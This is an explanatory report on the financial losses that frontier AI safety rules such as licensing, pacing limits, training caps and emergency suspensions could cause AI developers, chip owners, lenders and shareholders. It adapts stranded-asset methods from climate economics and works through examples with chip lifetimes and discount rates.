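# Financial losses to AI developers and investors from safety rules that restrict frontier development

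## What has been invested in frontier AI, and what it means to strand it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train models at or near the highest current capability. They and their investors have paid for very large amounts of computing equipment, expecting to be allowed to keep building and selling stronger systems. A government's safety rules might restrict this by capping the computation used in any one training run, slowing the yearly growth in what models can do, or requiring a licence before a company releases a model. Chips, buildings, contracts and shares bought with the restricted activity in mind could then lose much of their value and become what economists call stranded assets.

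### Training, inference and the parties who pay for them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its weights in small steps until it does better on example text or practice tasks. A single training run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. When a user types a question, chips in a data centre use the weights to compute an answer. A developer pays for training before it can sell the model, and pays for inference as customers use it.

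The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) notes in *Financing the AI Buildout* that training and inference also differ in where they can be located. Training doesn't require quick responses to users, so a training campus can be far from cities, wherever power is cheap and plentiful. Inference often does, which favours sites near users. A rule that ends training at a remote campus may therefore leave its owner with a mediocre inference site.

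OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from others. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that neither has a public credit rating or could finance large infrastructure alone, so they rely on cloud companies with strong credit. The biggest buyers of data-centre capacity (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle) are called hyperscalers. All except Meta run a public cloud business, and Google and Meta also train their own frontier models. Neoclouds are younger, more indebted cloud companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, mostly to developers and hyperscalers. One is CoreWeave, which was a small cryptocurrency miner four years ago. Another is Nscale, a London company that had 25,000 advanced chips running in August 2026 and plans for nearly 500,000, according to *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* in Hindustan Times.

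Upstream of the AI developers, Nvidia designs processors and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Data-centre builders construct the buildings, secure the electricity and rent out the space on long leases. Banks, bondholders and private credit funds (funds that lend directly to companies) provide loans secured by the rent. Shareholders own what is left after everyone else has been paid.

A single project can involve most of these parties. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building a data centre in Texas that it leases to Fluidstack, a partner of Anthropic. When costs rose, Cipher agreed to cover the first $359 million of the overrun and issued an $850 million convertible bond, Hindustan Times reported. The bondholders now depend in part on Anthropic's demand for computing, though they may never have dealt with the company. The roles also overlap. OpenAI backs SB Energy, a builder that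 has yet to complete a data centre, and would also provide most of the $430 billion that SB Energy's contracts could bring in.

### Four kinds of asset

Physical assets are the most visible investment. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the data centre building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure such as substations, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Chips have a short economic life because better ones keep coming out, while the building and the grid connection can outlast several generations of chips. These assets also differ in their next-best use, meaning the most valuable lawful use left once a rule restricts the planned one. Another industry could use the substation but would have much less use for a rack of AI processors.

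A compute commitment binds a developer to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not it uses that capacity. Anthropic has made large commitments, including a $45 billion agreement with Nscale. These contracts are assets for the supplier, and Oracle reported $664 billion in contracted future revenue, according to International Business Times, in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Hyperscalers also make such commitments, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites a count by the credit-rating agency Moody's of about $970 billion in their lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets. The Bank for International Settlements calls similar arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. A rule that stops training would leave the developer paying for capacity it cannot use as planned. If the developer could not pay,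 or had a right to end the contract, the supplier would lose the income instead.

The intangible assets are model weights, unpublished research and teams of people who know how to work together. These are hard to value. Weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and their value depends on whether the company is allowed to run them and how long it takes for a better model to replace them. A team has no resale price, and its members can leave. Companies generally book research as an expense in the year they pay for it, so most of this value is never recorded as an asset. If a rule destroyed it, the company might not record a write-down (an accounting entry that lowers an asset's recorded value).

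Financial claims, chiefly shares and loans, are rights to the income from everything above. Their market prices reflect losses quickly, which makes them a convenient measure, but adding them to the other assets counts the same loss twice. Meta, for example, sold 80 percent of its Hyperion data centre project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. If a rule halved the value of the buildings, that single loss might appear in the venture's accounts, in the price of its bonds and in Blue Owl's shares. An estimate can count either the physical assets, contracts and know-how or the financial claims on them, but not both.

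### How much money is involved

Four companies account for much of the spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected each company's capital spending plans for 2026, first in January and again after the autumn results.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
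| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They had already spent $1.1 trillion from the start of the AI boom in 2023 to the end of June 2026, according to a Financial Times count that the Chinese finance site 金融界 relayed in *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026). The third quarter brings the total to about $1.3 trillion.

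That figure is a rough measure of investment in frontier AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) says hyperscalers' capital spending covers data-centre structures, land, servers and networking equipment, and cautions that all such sources have problems of attribution and scope. Some of the money pays for ordinary cloud services or advertising systems that no frontier rule would restrict, but the total can miss buildings that outside investors own and lease to the hyperscalers.

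The companies rely more on outside money each year. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*, a Financial Express article citing a Reuters analysis, reports that the four companies and Oracle together invested $556.9 billion from January to September 2026, more than the $542.9 billion their operations brought in. The difference has to come from savings, lenders and new shareholders.

The September draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* gives the broadest estimate of future investment, about $10.3 trillion in the United States from 2025 to 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the country to complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, measured by the electrical power a site can draw, by 2032 and a further 118 gigawatts later. A gigawatt of AI campus costs about $41 billion, and the estimate includes only the part of the spending that falls between 2025 and 2032. That would average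 3.63 percent of US economic output a year. Railways, the costliest earlier case, took 2.2 percent in the late 1800s, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Goldman Sachs estimates $5.3 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, counting only the large technology companies.

A safety rule can strand only money that investors have already spent or can no longer avoid paying. The sum at risk is therefore smaller than $10.3 trillion, most of which has not been spent yet. If a rule arrived in 2027 and a company dropped a campus planned for 2031, the company would lose an opportunity and perhaps a deposit, but it would keep the construction money.

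### Which losses belong to a rule

A stranded asset is one that loses much or all of its value before the end of its expected life because of a change its owner did not plan for. In this report, that change is a safety rule, though many AI assets will lose value without one.

Overbuilding can strand AI investments, because rents fall if companies install more chips than customers want. Demand can also disappoint where nobody overbuilt. The Business Times, for example, in *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, tied the share-price falls of October 2026 to weaker growth in the companies' core businesses and doubts about the payoff from AI. Better chips make old ones uncompetitive. Data centres can also fail to get electricity when they need it. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, drawing on the BBC, reported that Microsoft gave up its part in a £2 billion Nscale data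 centre at Loughton, in Essex, after it emerged that the site might get grid power only in the 2030s instead of by the end of 2026.

Some losses come from rules that have a purpose other than AI safety. More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other limits on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Financial Times research reported by Hindustan Times. Residents often complain about nuisance and electricity prices. Losing a permit this way costs a builder as much as losing it to a safety rule, but the loss is little guide to the cost of restricting dangerous models.

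Losses from a company's own decision to pause are harder to classify. A developer that halts a training run because of alarming test results leaves chips idle, as a ban would, but it chose to stop and can restart when it likes. If it would have stopped anyway, a rule ordering it to stop adds no loss for as long as the voluntary pause would have lasted. If it stops only because it expects a regulator to step in, the expected rule causes part of the loss.

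### The world without the rule

All of this comes down to a comparison. The loss from a rule is the value the asset would have had without the rule, minus the value it has with the rule in its next-best use:

loss = V(no rule) − V(rule)

The loss caused by a rule is measured from the asset's market value just before the rule, regardless of what the owner paid. Suppose, using invented figures, that two years after opening, newer chips have reduced the market value of the $8.2 billion campus to $5 billion. A rule then forbids large training runs, and the campus, now used only for inference, is worth $3.5 billion. The owner has lost $4.7 billion since opening, and the rule caused $1.5 billion of that.

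Nobody observes V(no rule), and an owner who wants sympathy or compensation has reason to claim that everything would have gone to plan. The plans are ambitious. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in yearly revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return, CNA reported, compared with roughly $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined today. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein judged only about 35 percent of the planned US data-centre pipeline credible. In a November survey of fund managers by Bank of America, 52 percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. But none of the 180 senior technology executives at large US companies whom PYMNTS itself surveyed planned to cut their AI budget.

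A fair baseline must therefore give bad outcomes some weight. Suppose there was a one-in-five chance that demand would have slumped anyway, and that in a slump the campus would be worth $2 billion with or without the rule. Its expected value without the rule is 0.8 × $5 billion + 0.2 × $2 billion, or $4.4 billion. With the rule it is 0.8 × $3.5 billion + 0.2 × $2 billion, or $3.2 billion. The expected loss drops from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion, and a higher chance of a slump would shrink it further. The baseline should also allow for the chance that, without this rule, a serious accident would have frightened customers away or brought a harsher rule later. That chance is very hard to estimate, but leaving it out treats it as zero.

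### Private loss and social loss

An owner's loss, even when calculated correctly, is different from the cost to society. A private loss leaves an owner poorer, while a social loss occurs when useful resources go to waste, for example because chips stand idle or engineers do work that is worth less to people than what they would otherwise have done.

Much of a private loss can be a transfer to other companies or customers. If a rule holds back one developer and its customers move to a rival, the first company's shares fall and the rival's rise. If training stops and computing becomes cheap, chip owners collect less rent, but everyone who rents chips for inference pays less. If $0.5 billion of the $1.5 billion loss on the campus came from lower rents for customers who would have used the same chips anyway, those customers are $0.5 billion better off. At most, the remaining $1 billion comes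 from the chips doing less valuable work.

Some owners of existing data centres may even gain. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that shortages of chips or power could raise the value of these data centres by preventing new construction. A rule against new data centres would have the same effect for as long as demand held up, so builders with half-finished sites would bear the cost and their established competitors would charge more.

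The social loss can also be larger than the private one. Users might have gained far more from a better model than they paid for it, for example in medicine. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect to keep, so they don't measure these missed benefits, or the harm avoided if the better model would have been dangerous. A large fall in share prices after a new rule is therefore good evidence that investors are poorer, but only weak evidence of how much everyone else has lost.

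## How stranded-asset analysis works, and how well it fits AI companies

The usual way to estimate such losses comes from climate economics, where it is used to estimate how much limits on carbon emissions would reduce the value of coal mines, oil fields, pipelines and the companies that own them. The basic calculation applies to any asset, but the climate results are a less certain guide to AI, because an oil field can last for decades and has hardly any other use, while chips go out of date within years and can be used for other work.

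### Unburnable carbon

The research group Carbon Tracker studies how financial markets treat fossil fuels. Its 2011 report *Unburnable Carbon* starts from a carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit without exceeding a temperature target. Governments had agreed at Cancún in December 2010 to limit warming to 2°C. The Potsdam Institute calculated that the world could emit 886 billion tonnes from 2000 to 2050 and still have an 80 percent chance of meeting that target. The world emitted 321 billion tonnes in the first decade, leaving 565 billion.

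Carbon Tracker then calculated that burning all the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would emit 2,795 billion tonnes, nearly five times the remaining budget. About four-fifths of the reserves would therefore have to stay in the ground until 2050 unless the emissions were captured. The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies held reserves that would emit 745 billion tonnes. If every owner could burn only one-fifth of its reserves, these companies' share would be 149 billion tonnes, and up to 80 percent of their reserves would be liable to write-downs. Stock markets valued the companies at $7.42 trillion. Carbon Tracker argued that investors were paying for fuel nobody could burn, and called this a carbon bubble.

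This calculation is in tonnes of carbon dioxide, which don't convert directly into dollars. Coal made up 65 percent of the potential emissions but earns less per tonne of carbon dioxide than oil does, so losing 80 percent of the tonnes doesn't necessarily mean losing 80 percent of the value. Fuel that a company would have sold in 2045 also adds little to its share price today. The carbon budget depends on modelling choices too. In a 2013 update with the London School of Economics, Carbon Tracker raised it to 900 billion tonnes for the same 80 percent chance, which still left most reserves unburnable.

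### From tonnes to money

Estimating the loss requires estimating both what investors expected to sell and what they would sell instead. *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) simulates both. It combines a model of the world economy, covering 59 regions and 43 industries, with models of the climate, fuel supply and the spread of new technologies. In the simulation, the most expensive fuel that buyers still need sets the world price. When demand falls, the most expensive sources, such as oil sands and deep offshore wells, close first.

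The researchers compared three futures. In the first, fuel use follows the International Energy Agency's projections, which they used to represent what investors expect. In the second, solar power and electric cars keep spreading on their current path with no new climate policy. The third adds policies that give a 75 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C. They also ran versions with a "sell-out", in which low-cost producers such as Saudi Arabia pump faster because they expect the market to shrink. AI developers might similarly speed up their work before a rule takes effect.

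The loss is expected fuel revenue (quantity times price) minus actual revenue, added up to 2035. If investors expected the first future and got the third with a sell-out, they would lose about $12 trillion, or $4 trillion after discounting future sales at 10 percent a year. If they had already expected the second future, they would lose $9 trillion, or $3 trillion discounted. Roughly a quarter of the $12 trillion therefore comes from investors misjudging technology, not from new climate policy. The other $9 trillion includes the effect of the sell-out as well as that of new policy.

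The choice of baseline affected the estimated loss more than the technical assumptions did. Mercure and colleagues varied inputs such as the costs of renewables and electric cars, and estimated that the resulting uncertainty in the loss was at most 21 percent. They also found that world output changed by less than 1 percent, because fuel importers gained roughly what exporters lost.

The estimate overstates the owners' loss because it counts lost sales without subtracting some of the running costs a company saves when it stops pumping. But it also leaves out financial contagion, in which banks that have lost money lend less to everyone. The losses from contagion can be far larger than the original loss. Mercure and colleagues note that a fall of about $0.25 trillion in the value of subprime mortgages led to a $25 trillion fall in world stock markets. Later research traced fossil-fuel losses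 to the final owners of the shares.

### The loss formula and a worked example

For an AI asset, the general formula, V(no rule) − V(rule), can be written out in terms of cash flows after running costs:

loss = PV(no rule) − max[PV(planned use under the rule), PV(next-best use)]

PV stands for present value, the value today of money due in the future. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $3.2 billion due in one year is worth $3.2 billion ÷ 1.1, or $2.9 billion, today. The same sum due in two years is worth $3.2 billion ÷ 1.1², or $2.6 billion. The "max" means the owner picks whichever lawful use is worth more. Analysts studying fossil fuels can mostly ignore this choice, but for chips it can determine the entire result.

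Suppose a company buys chips for $10 billion. The chips earn $3.2 billion a year, after running costs, for five years and are then worthless. Those earnings are worth $12.1 billion on the day of purchase, so the investment looks sound. A year later, when the remaining four years of earnings are worth $10.1 billion, a rule restricting training takes effect.

| What happens to the chips | Yearly earnings afterwards | Loss |
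|---|---|---|
| (a) The owner re-lets all training capacity for inference at the old price | $3.2 billion | zero |
| (b) A glut of computing cuts earnings by 40 percent | $1.92 billion | $4.1 billion |
| (c) Half the capacity stands idle for good | $1.6 billion | $5.1 billion |
| (d) Half the capacity stands idle for one year | $1.6 billion, then $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

The same number of chips stand idle in (c) and (d), but the permanent stoppage costs over three times as much. In (b) the owner loses $4.1 billion even though every chip is in use. If the owner could either keep the old price with half the chips idle or rent them all out at the lower price, they would choose the lower price, and the formula would give the smaller loss.

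Company accounts may show a much smaller loss. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that under American rules a company compares the book value of its equipment with the undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to bring in. It writes the equipment down to market value only if the cash is lower. If the company in the example spreads the $10 billion evenly over five years, the chips' book value after one year is $8 billion. In (b), the remaining cash adds up to $7.7 billion, so the company must record a write-down, which would be about $1.9 billion if the chips' market value is $6.1 billion. In (d), the cash adds up to $11.2 billion, so there is no write-down. A glut that cut earnings by 35 percent would also cause no write-down, although the owner would be $3.6 billion worse off.

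### How long chips last

Mercure and colleagues give lifetimes of 15 to 30 years for oil wells, 20 to 30 for tankers and about 50 for pipelines, though a shale oil venture may last only two years. At a 10 percent discount rate, a tanker with steady earnings and a 30-year life retains 97 percent of its opening value after four years. The chips in the example would retain 24 percent. An AI company with a few years' warning of a rule could stop replacing its chips and lose little on them, but the owner of a new pipeline could not avoid losses this way.

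Data centres also contain parts that last much longer than chips. Microsoft extended the accounting life of its offices and data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years in October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The article cites a 2024 Uptime Institute finding that data centres typically operate for 10 to 15 years. Power lines can outlast the customer they were built for. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a utility may be left with a stranded connection if a data-centre project falls through or uses much less electricity than announced. These longer-lived parts resemble fossil-fuel assets more closely than chips do, and they made up $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion training campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced.

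There is a long-running accounting dispute over how long the chips last. Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it, so assuming a longer life lowers each year's expense and raises reported profit. Google and Microsoft each assumed three years for servers and network equipment in 2020 and six years by 2023, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech's Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*. Amazon went from four years to six, then back to five in 2025. Feeley's (2026) *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* reports, from Meta's annual filing, that the company's move to 5.5 years in January 2025 added $2.59 billion to that year's profit.

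Michael Burry, the investor of *The Big Short*, thinks these lives are too long. According to the National Law Review, he believes that companies really replace the hardware every two or three years, and that the big cloud companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Jarc, another sceptic, told Fortune (2025) that the true economic life is one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips annually and AI companies keep demand up by subsidising their users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, says its chips have a useful life of up to a decade.

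Lenders take a middle view. Banks typically assume that chips will last three to four years, a portfolio manager said in Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom*, and some lenders want stronger guarantees before accepting chips as security. Lenders have reason to be cautious even if the chips are likely to last, because they gain nothing when a chip does better than expected. An S&P director told Reuters that chips had so far worked "well north of five years", as Nvidia claims, but that S&P still valued them conservatively.

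Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Chips rarely break. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that operators of one American research cluster replaced six of 1,056 Nvidia chips, over periods of 146 days for the newer model and 895 for the older. Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch. But a working chip may earn very little. Rajgopal warns that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off. The lifetime that matters for a stranding estimate is the period in which a chip earns more than it costs to run.

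To estimate how long chips stay useful for frontier training, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training computation. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Companies often buy a chip some time after its release, so they may use it for frontier training for less time than that. A rule restricting this training would then take away only a few years of use, after which the owner would have moved the chip to other work anyway.

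The estimated loss depends heavily on how long the chips are assumed to last. If the chips in the example still earn $3.2 billion a year and the same glut cuts earnings by 40 percent after year one, chips with a three-year life lose $2.2 billion, while chips with a ten-year life lose $7.4 billion. The loss also depends on when the chips earn their money, and Zeoli argues that they earn most of it early. If yearly earnings ran at $5 billion, $4 billion, $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion, the chips would be worth the same $12.1 billion at purchase, but only $8.3 billion would remain after one year. The glut would then cost $3.3 billion instead of $4.1 billion. So if chips lose value as fast as Burry says, a safety rule should strand less of it.

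### Moving chips from training to inference

Owners already routinely move chips to less demanding work as they age. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes a chip that trains models for its first two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and then runs batch jobs, which nobody is waiting for. If the owner could switch the chip from training to answering requests early and at the old price, a ban on training would cost nothing, as in case (a).

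*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, disputes that the market for older chips is big enough. Most businesses rent inference from the large cloud companies and would have no use for a chip of their own. A buyer needs a building with power and cooling, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies that have chips to sell. Newer chips also do more work per unit of electricity, so where power is scarce, an owner may do better to replace a working chip with a new one.

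The centre supported this with rental prices. An H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, had cost more than $8 an hour to rent at its peak and about $2.10 in December 2025. Digital Citizen reports that the rate then rose during 2026 from just under $2 towards $3, and Feeley quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing remained scarce. Zuckerberg runs one of the largest fleets of these chips and benefits if they look valuable, but the rise in rental prices is consistent with his claim.

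The recovery weakens the claim that old chips soon become worthless. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen under a safety rule, because developers were still buying computing for training at the time. A strict rule would remove that demand and put the same chips on the inference market all at once, causing the kind of glut that Princeton CITP worries about, though for a different reason.

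Its size would depend on how much computing goes to training. *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade*, a 2026 investor note from the bank UBS, puts the share at about half of AI computing demand but doesn't explain how UBS arrived at the figure. The line between training and inference is also blurred, because some training methods require a model to generate huge numbers of practice answers, which is technically inference. Developers also spend computing on small experiments as well as on the large runs that produce new models, so a rule aimed only at the largest runs would displace less than half of demand.

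If the UBS figure is right, a complete ban on training would double the computing available for inference. How far chip rents fell would depend on how much more computing customers bought at lower prices. If halving the price doubled the amount they bought, rents would have to fall by half for every chip to be used. If halving the price quadrupled it, rents would have to fall by only 29 percent. The owner's earnings would fall by a larger percentage than rents, since electricity would cost the same. Chips that had never trained a model would also lose income, because they compete for the same customers. The share of chips used for training therefore limits how many a rule can displace, but the remaining chips can lose value too.

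Owners could recover much of this loss over time. If demand for inference were doubling every year, customers would absorb the extra capacity within about a year, and the loss would look more like case (d) than case (b). But some of that growth comes from better models, so a rule that prevented them might slow the growth while owners still had spare capacity to fill.

Chips that cost the most to run per unit of output are the most likely to sit idle, just as the costliest oil sources close first in Mercure and colleagues' model. Equipment built specially for training could also lose more value than average. A large training run needs fast connections between thousands of chips, and an owner who switches to inference may recover little of what those connections cost.

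### Computation has no carbon budget

Carbon Tracker could estimate unburnable reserves before any government had written the necessary rules, because climate science supplied the limit. There is no agreed figure for how much total computation the world can safely use, or how capable an AI model can safely become, so an analyst cannot work out how many chips are too many.

The climate effects of fossil fuels are also unusually easy to add up, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect wherever it is emitted, and each tonne of coal releases a roughly known amount. But the danger from computation depends on what a developer does with it. A million chips that serve a harmless model may pose less risk than ten thousand that train a dangerous one. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed computation budget would allow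 more capable models every year. Chips can also repeat the same calculations, whereas coal is used up when it is burned.

An analyst could still invent a budget, but the result would depend on the budget chosen. If governments allowed 20 percent of current training, and UBS is right that training takes half of all computing, 40 percent of computing capacity would need another use. If governments limited only the size of each run, a developer might fill the same chips with smaller runs, leaving no capacity to reassign. Dollar estimates based on the first rule would therefore be useless for the second.

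Mercure and colleagues' method of comparing futures is therefore easier to apply to AI than Carbon Tracker's budget. An analyst can compare what investors expect with what would happen under a specified rule, then repeat the comparison for other rules. This gives several estimates with no natural way to choose among them, so a single figure for "stranded AI assets" would mostly reflect its author's guess about future policy. Fossil-fuel estimates have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the temperature target narrows the range of policies worth modelling.

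### When the chips stay busy and the shares fall

Because AI hardware has a short life and flexible uses, a safety rule would probably strand less of it than a carbon rule strands of oil equipment. This reasoning doesn't apply to shares in AI developers, because their price depends on how fast investors expect the company to grow.

Suppose a developer expects to have $2 billion left for its shareholders next year, and investors expect that sum to grow by 7 percent a year forever. At a 10 percent discount rate, the company is worth $2 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.07), or $66.7 billion. If a rule leads investors to expect growth of 3 percent instead, the value falls to $2 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or $28.6 billion. Shareholders have lost 57 percent, even though the developer has kept all its customers and its chips are still running. If the developer rents its chips, the company that owns them might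 lose nothing.

The listed companies that Carbon Tracker studied had reserves that engineers could measure, whereas much of a frontier developer's value comes from models it has not trained yet. The formula applies to the developer's shares as it does to any asset, but a large part of what shareholders lose is profit they hoped for rather than money already spent.

Selling the company's assets would recover little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that when a start-up defaults, its intangible assets are often hard to sell or worth little, and that California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

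A rule could also help a developer in ways that a simple growth calculation misses. New models normally displace old ones within months. If no company may train a better one, today's best model keeps its customers for longer, and its owner saves the cost of training a successor. For a company with a popular product, those savings might offset much of the lost growth. This works only if the rule also binds the company's competitors. UBS notes that Chinese models' share of usage among the ten most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, rose from under 1.2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent. OpenRouter's customers may switch more readily than most, but a rule confined to one country would give other customers a reason to switch too.

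Chip designers depend on growth even more directly. Nvidia has already been paid for the chips in its customers' data centres, so it loses nothing if a data centre stands idle, unless it has guaranteed the chips' value to a lender. But it could lose future orders. UBS thought that lasting limits on frontier models could slow the training cycle and weaken investors' confidence in chip demand, though it expected only a marginal effect unless the restrictions became much broader or lasted longer than markets expected. By then, semiconductor companies had supplied more than half of that year's rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

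## Which restrictions would strand which investments

A safety rule might block a new model's release, slow development, limit training, stop the construction of data centres or cut off foreign buyers. Each restriction stops a different stream of income and so strands different assets. By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed versions of all five, but none had become law. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

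### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it as one of three serious frontier bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

A licensing rule delays the extra income from a new model, while older models stay on sale and the chips that trained the new one can start on its successor. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model would earn an extra $500 million a month for eight months before a better one replaced it, or $4 billion in all. If a two-month review delays the developer but not its rivals, the model still goes out of date on the same day, and the developer loses $1 billion. If reviews delay every developer equally, the same eight months of income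 arrive two months late, which costs about $60 million at a 10 percent annual discount rate. If the regulator refuses the license, the developer could lose the whole $4 billion.

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so it might add less delay than a reading of its text would suggest. Any wait that developers already face should be counted in the baseline.

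The FRONTIER Act has no such licensing system. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the original bill, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Complying would cost money, but developers could keep selling their products. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes as of 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

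The larger risk to investors comes from the bill's emergency orders. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop sales of a model that customers already use. If a model earned $1.5 billion a month and had a 2 percent chance each year of a three-month suspension, the expected loss would be $90 million a year, but a lender would worry more about the $4.5 billion that would be lost in an actual suspension.

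Anthropic has proposed a narrower power to suspend models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic has a financial interest in limiting this power, since the federal government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

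Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Her National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Today's chips will be worthless long before the first renewal, but the risk of losing a charter would lower share prices at once. The developer in the previous section was worth $66.7 billion because investors expected 7 percent growth forever. About 76 percent of that value comes from profits more than ten years away, so a one-in-ten chance of losing the charter at the first renewal would cut the company's value today by about $5 billion.

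Jayapal's framework would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure. Google, for example, might have to sell its data centres or its models. Both could stay in use, so the loss would come from having to sell in a hurry and from losing whatever the company gained by running them together.

### Pacing rules

A pacing rule limits how fast AI capability, or the inputs to development, may grow. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. Under such a rule, developers would still earn money from current products but would lose the income growth that investors expected from better models. Much of the loss would fall on shares and on contracts signed for future computing capacity.

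Suppose a developer trains on 1 gigawatt of capacity this year and has signed for 2 gigawatts next year and 4 the year after, at $12 billion per gigawatt per year. A rule then limits growth in training capacity to 50 percent a year, so the developer may train on only 1.5 gigawatts next year and 2.25 the year after. It must still pay for the capacity it cannot use for training, which comes to $6 billion next year and $21 billion the year after. It can recover some of this money by running models for customers or subletting the capacity.

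A limit on capability could strand more training hardware than a limit on inputs, because training methods keep improving. If methods become twice as efficient every year, and the rule lets the product of computation and efficiency double every year, a developer reaches the limit without adding any chips. Under an input limit, it could add chips up to the limit and still benefit from better methods.

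The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would reportedly limit growth in capability or inputs and delay most duties for 18 months. Jacobs's office announced an earlier outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which mentions neither the limits nor the delay. It lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so it is too early to estimate what the limits would cost.

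Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a different kind of speed limit, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. If developers normally finished a new model every eight months and could do nothing useful during a three-month wait, each model would take eleven months and progress would slow by 27 percent. In practice they could keep working with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller. Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, so a rule requiring that same delay would cost the company nothing extra.

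### Training caps and bans

A training cap forbids runs above a set amount of computation, while a ban or pause may stop all frontier development. The developer loses income from future models, and the owner of the training chips must find another use for them. As the previous section explained, the chip owner's loss depends on how much inference customers would buy at lower prices. Research teams are harder to redeploy. During a pause, a company either pays people who cannot do their main job or lets them go and loses their combined know-how as a team.

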